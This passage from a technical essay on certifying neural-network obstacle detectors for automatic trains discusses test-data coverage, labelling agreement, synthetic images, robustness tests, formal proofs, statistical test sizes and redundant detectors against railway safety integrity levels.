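A collection that covers every combination can still give a misleading average. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

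A detector has the same problem with rare postures and weather. Crouching people must appear far more often in the test data than trains meet them, or testers will have too few examples to find a weakness. Testers then have to weight the results by how often each situation occurs, which means estimating those frequencies. Wiesbrock proposes a model of the ODD that includes the frequencies and the links between conditions such as season and temperature, and works through part of one for automatic trains. Even rough frequencies were much better than none in the experiments Wiesbrock reports.

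Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to demonstrate both properties: completeness, meaning that the data span the ODD, and representativeness, meaning that they follow its intended distribution. EASA does not say how close the match has to be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

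D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the intended share of condition x and Q(x) is its share in the data. D is zero when the two match exactly. Suppose a railway runs 70% of its trains in daylight, 10% at dusk and 20% at night, but the images are 90% daylight, 2% dusk and 8% night. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.17. Stefani and colleagues call a value from 0.15 to 0.30 moderate and recommend collecting more data for the underrepresented conditions. They offer these limits as engineering guidance, and no regulator has adopted them.

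Their calculation handles one attribute at a time. A collection could have the right shares of dusk images and crouching people but no image of a crouching person at dusk. They therefore check combinations separately, and do so after correcting the proportions because adding images changes which combinations are present.

None of this covers attributes that nobody listed. CENELEC's criterion is that a situation missing from the training data should be sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice, and counting combinations of listed attributes can't establish that.

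### Labels and separate test data

Human labellers also make mistakes, which have the same effects as an automatic labeller's. For Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot, Walter and Hegemann require qualified maintenance staff to label the images using a written guide with rules and examples. Labellers can choose "uncertain" instead of guessing. Many uncertain labels suggest that the rules or the training are inadequate.

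They also suggest measuring how far labellers agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Simple agreement can mislead when obstacles are rare. Suppose two people each label 1,000 images and each mark 20 as showing a person, but only ten of those are the same images. They agree on 98% of the collection. However, two people who each marked 2% of the images at random would agree on 96.08%. Kappa measures the improvement over chance:

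kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Here, each labeller failed to mark half of the people the other marked. Two labellers can also agree and be wrong, since both can overlook the same person in the dark. Staged recordings avoid this problem.

The test images must also be new to the network. If developers shuffle all their video frames and set aside every tenth one for testing, nearly every test frame will have an almost identical neighbour in the training data, and the network may do well by recognising the scene. This is an example of data leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the training process and inflates the results. Splitting the collection by journey, location and person avoids the problem, but leaves far fewer independent cases than the number of frames suggests. OSDaR23, a public set of railway recordings,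 has only three sequences of 100 frames from a moving train, so those 300 frames are closer to three independent test cases than to 300.

### The gap between synthetic and real images

Training on artificial images can help make up for the shortage of real recordings. *RailSyn* (2026) reports that generated images improved nine railway obstacle detectors, by up to 4.9 points on a standard measure of detection quality. It also reports a small gain (72.6% to 73.1%) from 200 images of bad weather, but the test images were clean, so this is not evidence that the detector works better in bad weather.

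Testing on artificial images is riskier, for the reasons given earlier about simulators. *SynRailObs* (2025) describes a large synthetic collection of railway obstacles and reports that the images have visible errors in shadows, lighting and scale, and that few backgrounds show extreme conditions.

One compromise is to add virtual obstacles to real recordings. Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026), in *OSDaR-AR*, did this with OSDaR23, producing 18 sequences totalling 1,800 frames in which the obstacle keeps its place as the train moves. They checked the positioning by comparing a virtual marker with the real feature it should have covered. With their own positioning method, the average error was between 19 and 77 pixels, depending on the sequence and camera, although developers can correct for some of it. They also placed the obstacles just in front of the train. The crouching person in the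 earlier example is 240 metres away and 19 pixels high, so these sequences would be of little use for testing that case.

Looking realistic is not enough to make synthetic images valid for testing a network. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) warns that a network may process a realistic synthetic image differently from a real one, and that popular scores for visual similarity correlate poorly with how well networks perform their task. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) suggests a better way to judge artificial rain, by asking whether the gap between simulated and real conditions can be measured and whether it changes the test's conclusion.

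Paired real and synthetic images can show whether a network fails in the same situations in a simulator as in reality. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) describes running three frozen road-driving networks on real scenes and on synthetic copies with the same camera path, frame by frame. A railway supplier could stage 200 real encounters, each with one person, and recreate them in the simulator. Suppose the detector misses the person in ten real recordings and ten synthetic copies, but only two encounters are missed in both. Both failure rates are 5%, yet the simulator poorly predicts which situations are dangerous, and the failure rate it gives for situations not tested in reality could be badly wrong.

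Even a good match holds only for the kinds of scene the supplier has paired. Synthetic data are most useful where there are no real recordings to check them against. Walter and Hegemann recommend that developers generate the training images and the test images by different methods. Otherwise, the network may learn the peculiarities of one generator and then do well on a test that shares them.

### Robustness tests

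A robustness test starts with an image in which the detector correctly finds a person. Testers change the image in a way that should not affect the result, such as dimming it slightly or simulating a raindrop on the lens, and check whether the detector still finds the person. The original label remains valid, so one labelled image can supply many tests. The method works for networks of any size because testers only have to run the network.

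The changes also need to be tested together, because slight blur and slight darkness may each be harmless but together hide the person. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. With six kinds of change at five strengths each, every image has 15,625 versions, so testers again have to select combinations.

Robustness tests measure how the detector responds to the particular changes testers made to their existing images. Wiesbrock objects that such tests depend on the original data and so cannot reveal bias in that data. For example, if the original images show no crouching people, dimmed and blurred copies of them will not show any either.

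Some tests look for adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make the network fail. In a well-known example, a network classified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. Wiesbrock takes such work to suggest that someone can always find a counterexample. A single such failure reveals little about the failure rate in service. It matters more for security, if an attacker could alter the camera's images or put a misleading pattern beside the track.

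### Proofs of stability

A formal proof can cover every change to an input up to a stated size. Suppose one unit calculates a score of 3*a* − 2*b* + 0.5 from the brightness of two pixels, and a positive score means "obstacle". If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the score is 1.5. Changing each brightness by up to 0.1 can change the score by at most 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The score therefore stays between 1.0 and 2.0, and the answer remains "obstacle" for every image in that range. Testing each image could not show this, because there are infinitely many of them. If each brightness can change by up to 0.4, the score can fall to −0.5 and the proof fails.

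In a network with many layers, the calculation passes such ranges from each layer to the next. The ranges tend to become wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to prove that a stable network is stable. Exact methods avoid this but take much longer as networks grow.

Size is the main practical obstacle. The collision-avoidance network that Stefani and colleagues used has five inputs, while a one-megapixel colour image has three million values. In April 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* still described formal methods as often struggling to scale to deep networks. Work on guarantees for whole vision-based systems has also used small examples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, presented in October 2025, obtained rigorous safety bounds for an artificial model of perception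 and for the "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which a simulated car has to climb a hill.

Even with faster computers, it would still be unclear what to prove. When a person crouches instead of standing, far more pixels change than a stability proof allows for, and nobody has a formula that defines a person in terms of pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) proposed training an additional network to recognise the relevant property, so that the proof could refer to that network's output. This makes the proof possible, but the specification then includes a learned component, and evidence is needed about that component's errors too.

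A proof of stability also assumes that the original answer was right. If the detector misses a crouching person, a proof may show that it will miss them under every slight change in lighting.

### Explanation methods

Explanation methods are meant to identify what led a network to its answer. Many produce a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. If a detector passes all its staged tests but the heat maps highlight the orange vests that the actors wore for safety, the network may have learned to find vests, and the supplier should repeat the tests with people in ordinary clothes. Few other methods could find this mistake when the test results are perfect.

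According to Fraunhofer IKS, a partner institute contributed two related tools to the safe.trAIn project, a program called ScrutinAI and a measure called Semantic Performance Discrepancy. Both help people search systematically for weaknesses in a network.

Thomas and Conrad also hope to use explanation methods for traceability. For each micro-ODD, the developers would specify the required behaviour, give examples of inputs and outputs, and then identify the elements of the network that contribute to it. This would extend the trace from the training data into the network, but they do not demonstrate it on a detector. The same elements may also contribute to many behaviours, which would limit the trace's use to a reviewer.

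Engineers can produce heat maps for full-sized camera networks, so size is less of a barrier than it is for proofs, but people have to interpret the maps. A map that highlights a person shows which pixels mattered in one image, but the network may still be responding to something incidental about that person. The map also gives no failure rate. Such explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults in a detector than for showing that it works well.

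### Could this be enough for a low SIL?

Thomas and Conrad think that micro-ODDs, detailed tests and controls on data quality could together give a network integrity similar to Basic integrity, or perhaps an initial SIL. They do not specify which SIL, but they probably mean SIL 1.

Experience in aviation gives this some support. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a frozen network could meet all the applicable objectives for software at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. A later project, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), aimed for level C with a network that reads airport signs, and added both protective architecture and special machine-learning techniques. That fits Thomas and Conrad's opinion that most safety-critical applications need help from the rest of the system.

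But the level D result is weaker support than it looks. The network qualifies because the standard does not require detailed, traceable software requirements at that level, so nobody had to solve the traceability problem. Level D is also for failures with minor effects, whereas a person on the track who goes undetected may die.

It is reasonable to claim Basic Integrity for a trained network, since EN 50716 does not recommend against AI at that level. Basic Integrity would not be enough for a detector that has to stop the train for people, unless other equipment provided most of the protection.

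SIL 1 is harder to defend but still possible. EN 50716 does not make traceability mandatory at this level, and on the example line described earlier, a detector that failed in 1% of encounters would meet the numerical band. The supplier would still have to justify using a technique rated NR. Micro-ODDs and data checks would make that justification much stronger, because an assessor could see which situations the supplier had considered and how the detector performed in each. To show that the detector fails in at most 1% of encounters, the supplier would also need to measure its failure rate over enough independent encounters, with situations in realistic proportions. Micro-ODDs, data checks, proofs and heat maps would not establish that rate.

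## How much testing is enough?

If a detector recognises the person in every one of 299 independent test encounters, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of encounters. To claim at most 0.1% with the same confidence, the supplier needs 2,995 independent encounters without a failure. These numbers are easy to calculate, but the assumptions behind them are much harder to meet.

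### Tests without a failure

Suppose a detector fails in each encounter with probability *p*. It then succeeds in *n* independent encounters in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The supplier chooses *n* so that a detector with this failure probability would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of encounters:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure probability of 1%, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299. For 0.1% it is 2,995. When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*p*.

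The same reasoning applies to hourly rates. A function with a constant failure rate λ runs for *t* hours without failing with probability e^(−λ*t*), so the test must last about 3/λ hours. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, and 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years to accumulate the 300 million hours.

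In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and note that that many hours are hard to accumulate in practice. Their SIL 1 figure corresponds to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the band, and the lenient end would take a tenth of the time.

Staging encounters makes the test much shorter, because hours on empty track provide no evidence about how often the detector misses people. On the example line described earlier, 100 encounters per million train-hours depend on the detector, so a supplier would need about 3 million train-hours of normal running to observe 299 of them. At ten staged encounters a day, the test takes a month. However, a claim about misses per hour based on staged encounters also depends on the estimate of how often trains meet people.

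*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above that bound, the chance of seeing no failures in testing would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that this particular detector meets the target.

Good detectors will also often fail the test. A detector that misses in 0.5% of encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is still only 74%.

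### When the detector misses someone

A supplier can allow for a miss by planning a longer test. With one miss allowed, the condition becomes:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no misses and the second the chance of exactly one.

| Misses allowed | Encounters for 1% | Encounters for 0.1% | Hours for 10⁻⁵ per hour | Hours for 10⁻⁸ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
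| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 300,000 | 300 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 474,000 | 474 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 630,000 | 630 million |

The longer test is less likely to reject a good detector. A detector that fails in 0.1% of encounters has a 92% chance of passing the 473-encounter test, compared with 74% for the shorter test.

The supplier has to choose the row before testing starts. Suppose a team plans 299 encounters, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 473 as if that had been the plan. A detector that fails in exactly 1% of encounters can now pass at either 299 or 473, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending the test again after each further miss would raise that chance more.

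A supplier can use these extensions only if it does not change the detector. If the developers retrain the detector to correct the miss, the old count no longer applies directly.

### Frames and encounters

Video frames from the same encounter are not independent trials, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of encounters. Suppose a network finds the person in every frame of 30 encounters, each lasting ten seconds and filmed at ten frames a second. At 95% confidence, those 30 encounters support an upper bound of 9.5% on the probability of failure per encounter. A supplier who treated the 3,000 frames as independent trials would wrongly claim a bound of 0.1%.

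The error also affects predictions about the finished system. Suppose the network misses a person in 10% of frames, and the detector fails only if the network misses the person in ten consecutive frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of failure would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that in 2% of encounters the network misses the person in every frame, perhaps because they are lying down, and that in the other 98% it misses 8.2% of frames independently. It still misses 10% of frames overall. Its failure rate per encounter, however, is:

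0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082¹⁰ ≈ 2%

A faster camera or a longer run of frames can reduce only the second term, so the rate can't fall below 2%. The per-frame miss rate is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one the supplier has.

Testing single images properly is not much cheaper than testing encounters. Pai uses a general bound for the number of independent samples needed to estimate an error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further out:

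*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For the airport sign detector, with ε at 1.2 percentage points and δ at 0.1%, the bound requires 26,393 images. Images of the same sign are not independent, so a tester would need about that many different signs. At a 5% chance of error, the bound falls to 12,809 images, while a failure-free test of the actual target, one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations, requires 14,978 operations. The mission-level test is only slightly larger and measures the rate that matters for safety.

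Encounters can also depend on each other, for example if the testers film one actor on one curve all afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this by adding the probability that a test fails when the previous one failed. Suppose that this probability is 50% and that the detector fails in 1% of encounters overall. Its chance of passing the 299-encounter test then rises from 5% to 22%, because the same number of failures falls into fewer clusters. Bringing the chance back to 5% takes about 590 encounters. Varying the actor, clothing, place and day between encounters is a better remedy than running more encounters on the same curve.

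### Matching the test to service

An operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in service, and the overall failure probability follows from it:

failure probability = Σ (share of encounters of kind *i*) × (failure probability for kind *i*)

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to neural networks in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They weight each region of the network's possible inputs by how often inputs in that region occur, and call the result the probability of misclassification per random input. Pai describes their method as bottom-up because it starts with data and a trained network and works towards a failure rate.

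Suppose a detector fails in 0.2% of encounters by day, 4% at dusk and 1% at night. Its overall failure probability is 0.74% on a line where 70% of encounters happen by day, 10% at dusk and 20% at night, but 1.12% on a line where the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The same frozen detector therefore meets a 1% target on the first line but not on the second.

A supplier can draw 299 encounters in the proportions of the first line. If the detector never fails, this test supports a claim of 1% for that line, but only 30 of the encounters take place at dusk, so the failure rate at dusk could be as high as 9.5%. Alternatively, the supplier can run 299 encounters in each of the three conditions, 897 in all. If the detector never fails in this larger test, the 1% claim holds for any mixture of day, dusk and night. The larger test seems better value for a product that several railways will buy, particularly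 as nobody knows the proportions very accurately.

When there are many rare conditions, testers cannot run a full test for each. They can instead over-represent the difficult situations and weight the results, as described earlier (statisticians call this importance sampling). But if dusk encounters are twice as common as the supplier thinks, they contribute twice as much to the failure rate as the supplier estimates.

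The testers must also recognise every failure. If they notice only 80% of misses, they need 373 apparently failure-free encounters instead of 299. This is a small worry in a staged test, but a much harder problem with recordings from trains in service, where somebody has to find the people the detector overlooked.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a further difficulty with service records. If a monitor brakes a vehicle and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model.

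They also studied logs that record an error but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss. Even analysts who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A railway that plans to use service data should therefore log the type of each error, the component version, the conditions and enough of the recording to review the error later.

### Adding evidence from before the test

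The 299-encounter rule leaves out everything the supplier knew before the test. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results. An assessor rarely knows enough to write down a complete prior and has to invent some of its details, which can determine the answer when a test produces no failures.

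Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks the assessor for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no worse than an engineering goal ε, along with a lower limit that no real vehicle could beat. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claimed bound *p* after the test. With no failures, this worst prior places the favourable probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*, so that:

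confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The main example uses the American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as that. It designed them to be 100 times safer, and before road testing it is 90% confident that they are.

The company therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.11 by the difference between the two rates, 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, gives 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the classical rule. If the company had been only 10% confident at the start, it would need 476 million.

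The same formula can be applied to the obstacle detector. Suppose the goal is a failure probability of 0.1% and the claim is 1%.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Classical rule, no prior evidence | 299 |

Prior evidence reduces the amount of testing needed only if the initial confidence is above about 56%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise suggests that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) could make testing self-driving cars feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

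The weak point is the source of the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the record of similar systems that passed similar verification, and on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. An obstacle detector on an open line has few predecessors and, on its own, no simple subsystem to back it up. The data checks and robustness tests described earlier should raise an assessor's confidence, but nobody has recorded what fraction of detectors that passed them later met a 0.1% goal. Without that record, the 90% is largely a matter of opinion, and an assessor could reasonably insist on the 299.

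A single failure can also greatly increase the testing needed to support a claim that relies on prior confidence. In the car example, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 186 million miles if nobody dies, and 3.88 billion if one person does. The increase is so large because the worst-case prior now places the favourable 90% of the probability at the lower limit on the death rate, where a death would be almost impossible, so a single death is strong evidence against the car being safe. A supplier that expects an occasional miss therefore gains little from CBI unless it can also justify a realistic lower limit.

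However long the test runs, it can't support a bound lower than ε, because the prior contains no information below that point. The supplier also must not use the same encounters both to justify the 90% and as the test.

### Proof from the model itself

When it isn't feasible to accumulate the necessary operating hours, Braband and Schäbe propose analysing the model instead. In their view, machine learning fits a function to data much as a statistician fits a line to points, so the probability of an error in its output can be calculated. They would deduct that probability from the system's allowance for random dangerous failures.

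Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with a deliberately simple classifier that sorts objects as "left" or "right" using one measurement. The measurement is normally distributed in each group, and anything above a threshold counts as "right". For a SIL 1 function that works on demand, IEC 61508 allows a failure probability of up to 0.1. They allocate half of this to the hardware and half to the classifier. They then divide the classifier's 0.05 into 0.025 for misclassification and 0.025 for the chance that the estimates of the distribution are wrong.

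If the developers knew the distribution of "left" objects exactly, they could put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above its mean. If they estimated it from 100 examples, they would have to use unfavourable values for both the mean and the spread. That would move the threshold to about 2.6, and more "right" objects would fall on the wrong side of it.

This calculation relies on the assumption that the shape of the distribution is known, and the paper calls the example academic for that reason. Suppose 1% of the "left" objects belong to an unusual subgroup, half of which lie above the threshold. This would add 0.5 percentage points to the error rate, 50 times the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001. A sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no member of the subgroup.

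Braband and Schäbe discuss the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a sufficiently large neural network can come as close as desired to any continuous function. A suitable detector may therefore exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it, that the examples represent conditions in service, or that the true boundary between "person" and "no person" is continuous. Braband and Schäbe would restrict safety-critical uses to simpler types of model. Schäbe and Shubinsky (2024), in *How to Properly Apply Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, take a similar view and describe AI as a very flexible statistical model whose many parameters nobody can interpret.

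Braband and Schäbe end by asking what checkable assumptions would allow anyone to give a safety argument for a classifier trained on points on a plane, each in one of two classes, without knowing how the points arose. If nobody can do this for points on a plane, the approach looks hopeless for images with millions of values. Direct testing avoids the problem because it needs a representative sample of encounters but no theory of how pixels relate to people.

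Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, combine testing with an analysis of the network's structure. Gleirscher and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method for the freight-train detector:

1. Calculate the network's own classes of obstacle image. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way.
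2. Draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every class has appeared at least once, and repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is.
3. If a substantial number of images fit no class, retrain the network and start again.
4. Otherwise, suppose that one more class exists, containing real obstacles that the network reports as clear track, and give it a small probability.
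5. Calculate how many further draws would almost certainly find an image from the hidden class. If none turns up, conclude with the chosen confidence that no such class exists at that probability.

The second step is a version of the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. With 100 equally common classes, drawing every class at least once takes about 519 draws on average.

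Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this to plain sampling, which by one estimate they cite needs 10¹³ images to establish an error probability of 10⁻¹². But the 3/*p* rule still applies to their method. If the hidden class contains 0.1% of obstacles, each independent image has a 0.1% chance of belonging to it, however many other classes there are, so finding it with 95% probability takes at least 2,995 images.

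The classes do add a measure of coverage. Peleska and colleagues argue that an assessor needs to know that the tests exercised the whole trained network, which a plain count of images can't show. The calculation replaces parts of the network with smooth approximations, so the evidence holds only if the supplier shows that these behave like the installed version. The database must also contain a realistic variety of obstacles.

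### What simulation can add

A simulator can run a million encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a full-speed train. Its safest use is to search for failures. If the detector misses a simulated person crouching at dusk, the testers can stage the same scene on a real track with a dummy. Used this way, a poor simulator wastes some of the testers' time but does not create false confidence.

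Zhao and colleagues accept simulated operation as evidence only to the extent that people can trust the simulation. They reported in 2020 that Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven over 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles provide little evidence of safety if the simulator never produces the conditions that cause real failures.

Suppose the simulator can reproduce only some of the detector's failures. A million simulated encounters without a miss would put an upper limit of about three in a million on the rate of those failures. Failures it can't reproduce, such as misses caused by real glare, could still occur in 2% of encounters. Running more simulations would not reveal these misses, because every simulated encounter has the same error in how it draws glare.

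The supplier therefore has to show that real failures also occur in the simulator. To claim with 95% confidence that the simulator reproduces at least 90% of real failures, the supplier needs 29 real failures and must reproduce every one. If the detector fails in 1% of encounters, collecting 29 failures would take about 2,900 real encounters, nearly ten times as many as testing the 1% target directly.

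An older version of the detector could supply failures faster. If it missed 20% of people, collecting 29 failures would take only about 145 encounters. But training may have since removed the kinds of failure found in the old version, and the simulator most needs to reproduce the rare failures that remain in the current one.

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), simulation can also help justify the confidence held before the real test. In the railway example, raising that confidence from 50% to 90% reduces the real test from 326 encounters to 83. Simulated results would then replace 243 real encounters, so an assessor should ask how they compare with real failures before accepting the 90%.

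## Can the rest of the system make up for the component's errors?

A detector that misses one person in ten can still be part of a safe train if other equipment deals with most of its misses. Thomas and Conrad list several ways to do this, including conventional checkers, dissimilar detectors, monitoring in service, and plausibility checks against maps and odometry (the train's measurement of how far it has travelled). A railway can also restrict where and how fast the train runs.

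| Arrangement | When a miss by the network is still dangerous | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional checker with a veto | The checker accepts the wrong "clear" signal | It may be no better at finding people |
| Dissimilar detectors, any of which can brake | Every other detector misses the same person | Misses tend to coincide, and false alarms add up |
| Checks against a map and odometry | The network still reports the objects on the map correctly | The map contains no people |
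| Lower speed or a restricted area | The network goes on missing the person in the extra time, or people get into the area | Slower trains and fewer usable lines |

### A checker with a veto

In a doer-checker design, a complex component proposes an action and a simpler one can block it. CENELEC's version, the safety bag, is an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification. It ensures that the main computer's actions are safe, but not necessarily correct. Table A.3 recommends the technique at all four SILs, but none of the approved combinations includes it. A supplier who uses a safety bag therefore still has to choose or justify a full set of techniques.

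The chance of a dangerous failure is the chance that the doer makes a dangerous error, multiplied by the chance that the checker lets that error through. Pairing a doer with a checker works well for the energy-saving speed controller described earlier. If the controller asks for 140 km/h where the limit is 120, the protection system only has to compare two numbers. The supplier can assign the SIL to the protection system and keep the network at Basic Integrity.

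Obstacle detection is harder, because the checker would have to determine independently whether the track is clear. If a conventional checker could reliably detect people on the track, the railway would have little need for the neural network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that traditional monitors rely on a second source of observation, and that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

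### Two detectors and the same person

A supplier can instead install two detectors and have the train brake if either reports a person. If each detector misses 10% of people and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 1% of encounters (0.1 × 0.1).

Misses are rarely independent. Correlation measures the link between them, from 0 for no link to 1 if both detectors always miss the same people. With a miss rate *p* for each detector and a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is:

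P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7%. To reach the 1% that independence would give, each detector could miss only about 3.1% of people. With better detectors, assuming independence understates the joint rate by a larger factor. If each misses 1% of people, independence gives a joint rate of 0.01%, but a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.31%, which is 31 times higher.

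This can happen even if the two detectors share no parts. Suppose 10% of encounters are hard, perhaps because of fog, and each detector misses 59% of people in those encounters and 4.5% in the rest. Even if the detectors' misses are independent within each group of encounters, both miss the same person in about 3.7% of all encounters.

The rule for combining the detectors matters too. The table uses the same easy and hard encounters and assumes that each detector raises a false alarm on 1% of journeys, independently of the others.

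| Rule | People missed if independent | People missed with hard encounters | Journeys with a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two detectors reports a person | 1% | 3.7% | 2% |
| Brake only if both report a person | 19% | 16% | 0.01% |
| Brake if at least two of three report a person | 2.8% | 6.9% | 0.03% |

CENELEC suggests the first rule for simple systems that have a safe state, a condition such as standstill in which the system can do no harm. It suggests majority voting for systems without a safe state.

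Designers can also merge the data from several sensors before deciding whether anyone is there. This may reveal a person too faint for any one sensor to detect, but it puts all the data into a single channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that merged sensors on a self-driving car are redundant without being independent, and proposes separate channels, so the car can continue on radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) if there is mud on the camera.

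### Evidence of independence

CENELEC acknowledges that, in conventional software, separately written versions of a program too often fail on the same inputs, and that there is no effective way to assess how diverse two versions are. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks, even when they use different sources of data. Its experiments do not directly cover sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

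Different sensors have different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that the performance of camera-based detectors depends more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, while that of lidar-based detectors depends more on how fast the pedestrian is moving. This supports pairing cameras with lidar, but a person crouching motionless 240 metres ahead may be hard to detect with either.

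Faults can also affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay images before the system combines them with other data, and cases where bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. Detectors designed to find single faults may miss these combinations.

Using two detectors hardly shortens the test unless their misses can be assumed to be independent. By the method used earlier, 29 encounters without a failure show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 10% of people. If the misses are independent, two such tests seem to support a limit of 1% for the pair. Without that assumption, the supplier must show that the second detector misses at most 10% of the people whom the first one misses. This requires 29 misses by the first detector, with the second finding the person every time.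 If the first misses 10% of people, collecting 29 misses takes about 290 encounters, hardly fewer than the 299 needed to test the pair directly.

The most convincing evidence would therefore be a paired test, in which both detectors face the same encounters and the supplier counts the people whom both miss. This needs no estimate of the correlation. An assessor would also want reasons to expect the result to hold beyond the test:

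- The detectors use different physical principles, with separate computers, power supplies and mountings.
- Different people labelled the training data, so that one mistake about people lying down did not reach both detectors.
- The supplier has gone through the possible common causes, such as fog, snow, dirt, vibration and clock errors, and tested the pair under each.

### Maps, odometry and restrictions

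A train can use a map to check that its detector is working properly, although the map can't show where people are. The train can calculate from the map, its odometry and satellite positioning when a signal or a bridge should come into view. If the detector doesn't report it, the camera may be dirty or misaligned, and the train can slow down. If masts stand 60 metres apart, a train at 120 km/h can make this check about every two seconds. Passing the check is only limited evidence that the detector will find people, because a detector that reports every mast may still miss someone crouching at dusk.

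Odometry also helps with false alarms. A stationary object 240 metres ahead should be about 207 metres ahead one second later. If the reported distance does not change, the "object" may be a smear on the lens. But it could be something moving along the track, so the designers should be cautious about letting this check cancel a warning.

These checks introduce their own errors, as the coarse map did in Schäfer and Cichon's trial, so a map used for safety needs the same controls as any other safety-related data.

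Fences and lower speeds reduce what the detector has to do, and the speed limit can vary with the conditions. If fog cuts visibility to 100 metres, a train must run at about 38 km/h or less to stop in time, under the braking assumptions used earlier. The train needs a dependable measurement of visibility, which becomes part of the safety function. It also has to slow down before it enters the fog, because a train at 120 km/h needs hundreds of metres to slow to 38 km/h.

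### Sharing a computer

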